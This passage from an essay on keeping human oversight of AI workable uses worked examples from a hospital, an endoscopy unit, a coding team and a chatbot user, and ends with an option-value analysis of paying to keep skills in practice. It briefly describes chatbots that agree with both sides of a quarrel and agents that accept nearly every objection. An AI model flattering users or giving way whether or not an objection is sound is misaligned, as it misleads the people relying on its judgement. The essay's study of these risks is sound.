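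It is difficult to decide how long the test should remove the system, since no hospital could work without electricity for six months. The hospital still passes because its backup lasts long enough for specialists to restore the supply, as they did within a day after the Iberian blackout. The test should therefore remove the system for as long as it would take to restore it, and should count help from outside institutions if there is good evidence that it would arrive. Spain would have scored somewhat lower because its restart plan was untested.

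### An endoscopy unit

An endoscopy unit could check for the problem seen in the Polish study, in which doctors found fewer growths without AI, by switching the AI off for some patients. This would be hard for a single unit to do. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in the share of patients found to have a growth, it would need about 800 patients with AI and another 800 without. If it examined five patients a week without AI, that would take about three years. If the fall were real, about 48 of the 800 patients examined without AI would go home with growths that the doctors would otherwise have found, and a minority of such growths become cancer.

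It would be safer to leave the AI running on a second screen that only a nurse can see. The doctor examines part of the bowel unaided, and before the doctor moves on, the nurse points out anything the AI marked that the doctor missed. The unit can then measure the doctor's own performance without depriving the patient of the AI. The doctor may look less carefully because the nurse is there, but this is a much smaller problem than missing a tumour.

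The unit could plant errors by showing doctors recorded examinations in which the AI had missed a growth. If, for example, doctors who trained before the AI arrived found 38 of 50 such growths and those who trained with it found 27, the gap would be an early warning that the unit's next generation couldn't check the system. But recordings don't test how well a doctor moves the camera to see behind folds in the bowel, which is a large part of the skill.

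Reversals are almost useless here because a patient can't challenge a missed growth she doesn't know about. The unit could instead count patients who develop bowel cancer within a few years of a clear examination. But this is slow, and each unit sees few such cases, so several units would have to pool their results.

Restoring the function looks easier, because several companies sell these systems and doctors did colonoscopies without AI until recently. The dependence in this invented unit would still be ordinary, but only because enough of the older doctors still work there. The unit should probably act on the newer doctors' results now, while older colleagues can still teach them.

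### A team with coding agents

A software team can run all four measures fairly cheaply, because it can work on copies and undo most mistakes. These invented results come from ten programmers who use agents to write most of their code:

| Measure | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that reviewers caught | 30 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Correct changes they wrongly rejected | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
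| Reviewers' objections after which the agent changed its code | 70% | 95% |
| Typical time to repair a serious fault with the agents off | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| Time to move to another company's agent | 5 days | 2 days |

Two of the measures have improved, as the team can change suppliers faster and the agent accepts nearly every objection. But an agent that accepts every objection will also accept mistaken ones, so a 95% reversal rate may be a bad sign. The reviewers object to fewer changes than before and miss more than half of the planted faults. If the company's customers can tolerate only a four-hour breakdown, a simultaneous failure of the agents and the product would already put the team in trouble.

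The programmers may be as skilled as they were a year ago, but the product may have grown so much since then that anyone would need longer to find a fault. The team could check this by timing repairs to a part that hasn't changed. If those still take three hours, the problem is that nobody has learned the new code, as one might expect from the study in which programmers with an AI assistant scored lower on debugging.

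Managers should tell reviewers that some changes will contain planted faults, without saying which. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota caused an uproar because they had sent deliberately flawed changes, without asking permission, to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system. They wanted to see whether the reviewers would catch the flaws. A leading maintainer responded by banning contributions from the whole university.

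The team would have to repeat the test, since its results may be out of date within a few months. The Financial Stability Board points out that agents' abilities can change when they get new tools or instructions.

### Someone who asks a chatbot about her day

When a woman asks a chatbot what to cook, how to answer her sister's messages and whether to go out on Friday, there is no manager to test her and often no correct answer to compare with the chatbot's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this makes overreliance harder to detect in personal advice than in medicine or programming. They also distinguish narrow deskilling, such as getting slower at mental arithmetic, from a broad loss of skills like writing and judgement. People use these broad skills to evaluate all kinds of advice, so losing them could make it harder to notice that anything was wrong.

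She can still test the chatbot by describing a quarrel with her sister, then starting a new chat and describing it from her sister's side. If the chatbot agrees with both accounts, its support is very weak evidence that she is right. She would learn less by objecting to its advice, because chatbots often apologise and change their answer whether or not the objection is sound.

She could also stop using it for a while. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. On average, people who left felt slightly better and knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended, which suggests that some of them hadn't known how they would feel without it. Chatbots differ from social networks, but she could also find out how she feels without one by giving it up for a month.

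This would be a bad idea for some people. A quarter of the heavily dependent Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study had lost or rejected other people's support, and such a person may have nobody else to ask. A gentler test is for her to write down her own choice and her reason before she asks the chatbot, every day for two weeks. If the chatbot sometimes changes her mind and she can explain why, she is probably consulting it much as she would a sensible friend. It would be more worrying if she had nothing to write down.

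For her, the fourth measure is whether she has somebody else to talk to about these things. Switching to another chatbot may take her an afternoon, but making a close friend may take a year.

### Can one protection make up for another?

Averaging the four results into one score would be misleading. Suppose officials in one office notice 90% of the wrong drafts, but their manager lets them correct only 10% of the ones they notice. In another office, both figures are 50%. The average is 50% in each, but the first office corrects 9% of its wrong drafts and the second corrects 25%. Noticing and correcting are steps in one process, so a high rate at one step can't make up for a very low rate at the other.

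An independent safeguard can make up for a weak one. If an outside auditor finds and corrects half of all the wrong drafts, regardless of whether anyone else has noticed them, the share corrected at the first office rises from 9% to about 55%. Regulators similarly protect electricity customers who can't leave their supplier.

The safeguard also has to protect the same people the failure would harm. A housing office that can change suppliers in a day is protected against a price rise, but this doesn't help an applicant whom the new system wrongly refuses. The arithmetic also covers only one kind of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that multiplying every factor into one formula would hide important differences between the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and the same is true of less dramatic failures.

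### Paying for skill that nobody is using

An organisation that keeps its people in practice pays for it every week and may never need their skills. Many of the benefits also go to others. If the office's officials stay competent, a neighbouring town can borrow them in an emergency without having paid towards their practice, so each town may prefer to let the other pay.

In several countries, electricity grid operators deal with this by paying certain power stations to stay ready to restart the network and passing the cost on to all customers in their bills. Towns could similarly share the cost of a small team of housing officials who decide cases by hand. The towns would still have to make sure the team got enough practice. In the simulations described earlier, even people required to do 20% of their tasks without AI ended up with less than half their original skill.

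Unused skill is also valuable because it lets an organisation change its mind. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters when a decision can't easily be undone. A town unsure whether to build on a forest may do better to wait if it will soon know more, because it can build later but can't quickly regrow the forest.

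In an invented example, a housing office can keep its officials in practice for $40,000 a year. It thinks there is a 20% chance that its AI system will turn out to be unsound. If so, replacing it would cost $200,000 with practised officials and $900,000 without them. A year of careful testing would settle the question. Leaving out the $200,000 that the office would have to pay in any case, it has three choices:

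| Choice | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| Let the skill go now | 20% × $700,000 = $140,000 |
| Commit to 20 years of practice | 20 × $40,000 = $800,000 |
| Practise for one year, then decide | $40,000 |

If the office could choose only between the first two options, it should let the skill go. Because it can wait, its best choice is one year of practice, which saves $100,000 compared with giving up the skill at once. Heydari argues more generally that an arrangement that produces worse results today can still be better if the abilities it preserves are worth more later, after allowing for the cost of changing.

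The saving depends on the office learning something during the year, which it won't do if it pays for the practice but never plants an error or decides a file independently.

Real tests would rarely settle the question. If a good year reduced the chance that the system was unsound from 20% to 4%, letting the skill lapse would have an expected cost of $28,000, which is less than the cost of another year of practice, so the office could reasonably stop practising. But this sum includes only the office's own costs. If wrong decisions would also cost applicants $500,000 before anyone replaced the system, and practised officials would prevent most of that loss, another year of practice would be worth paying for, though perhaps not out of the office's budget.
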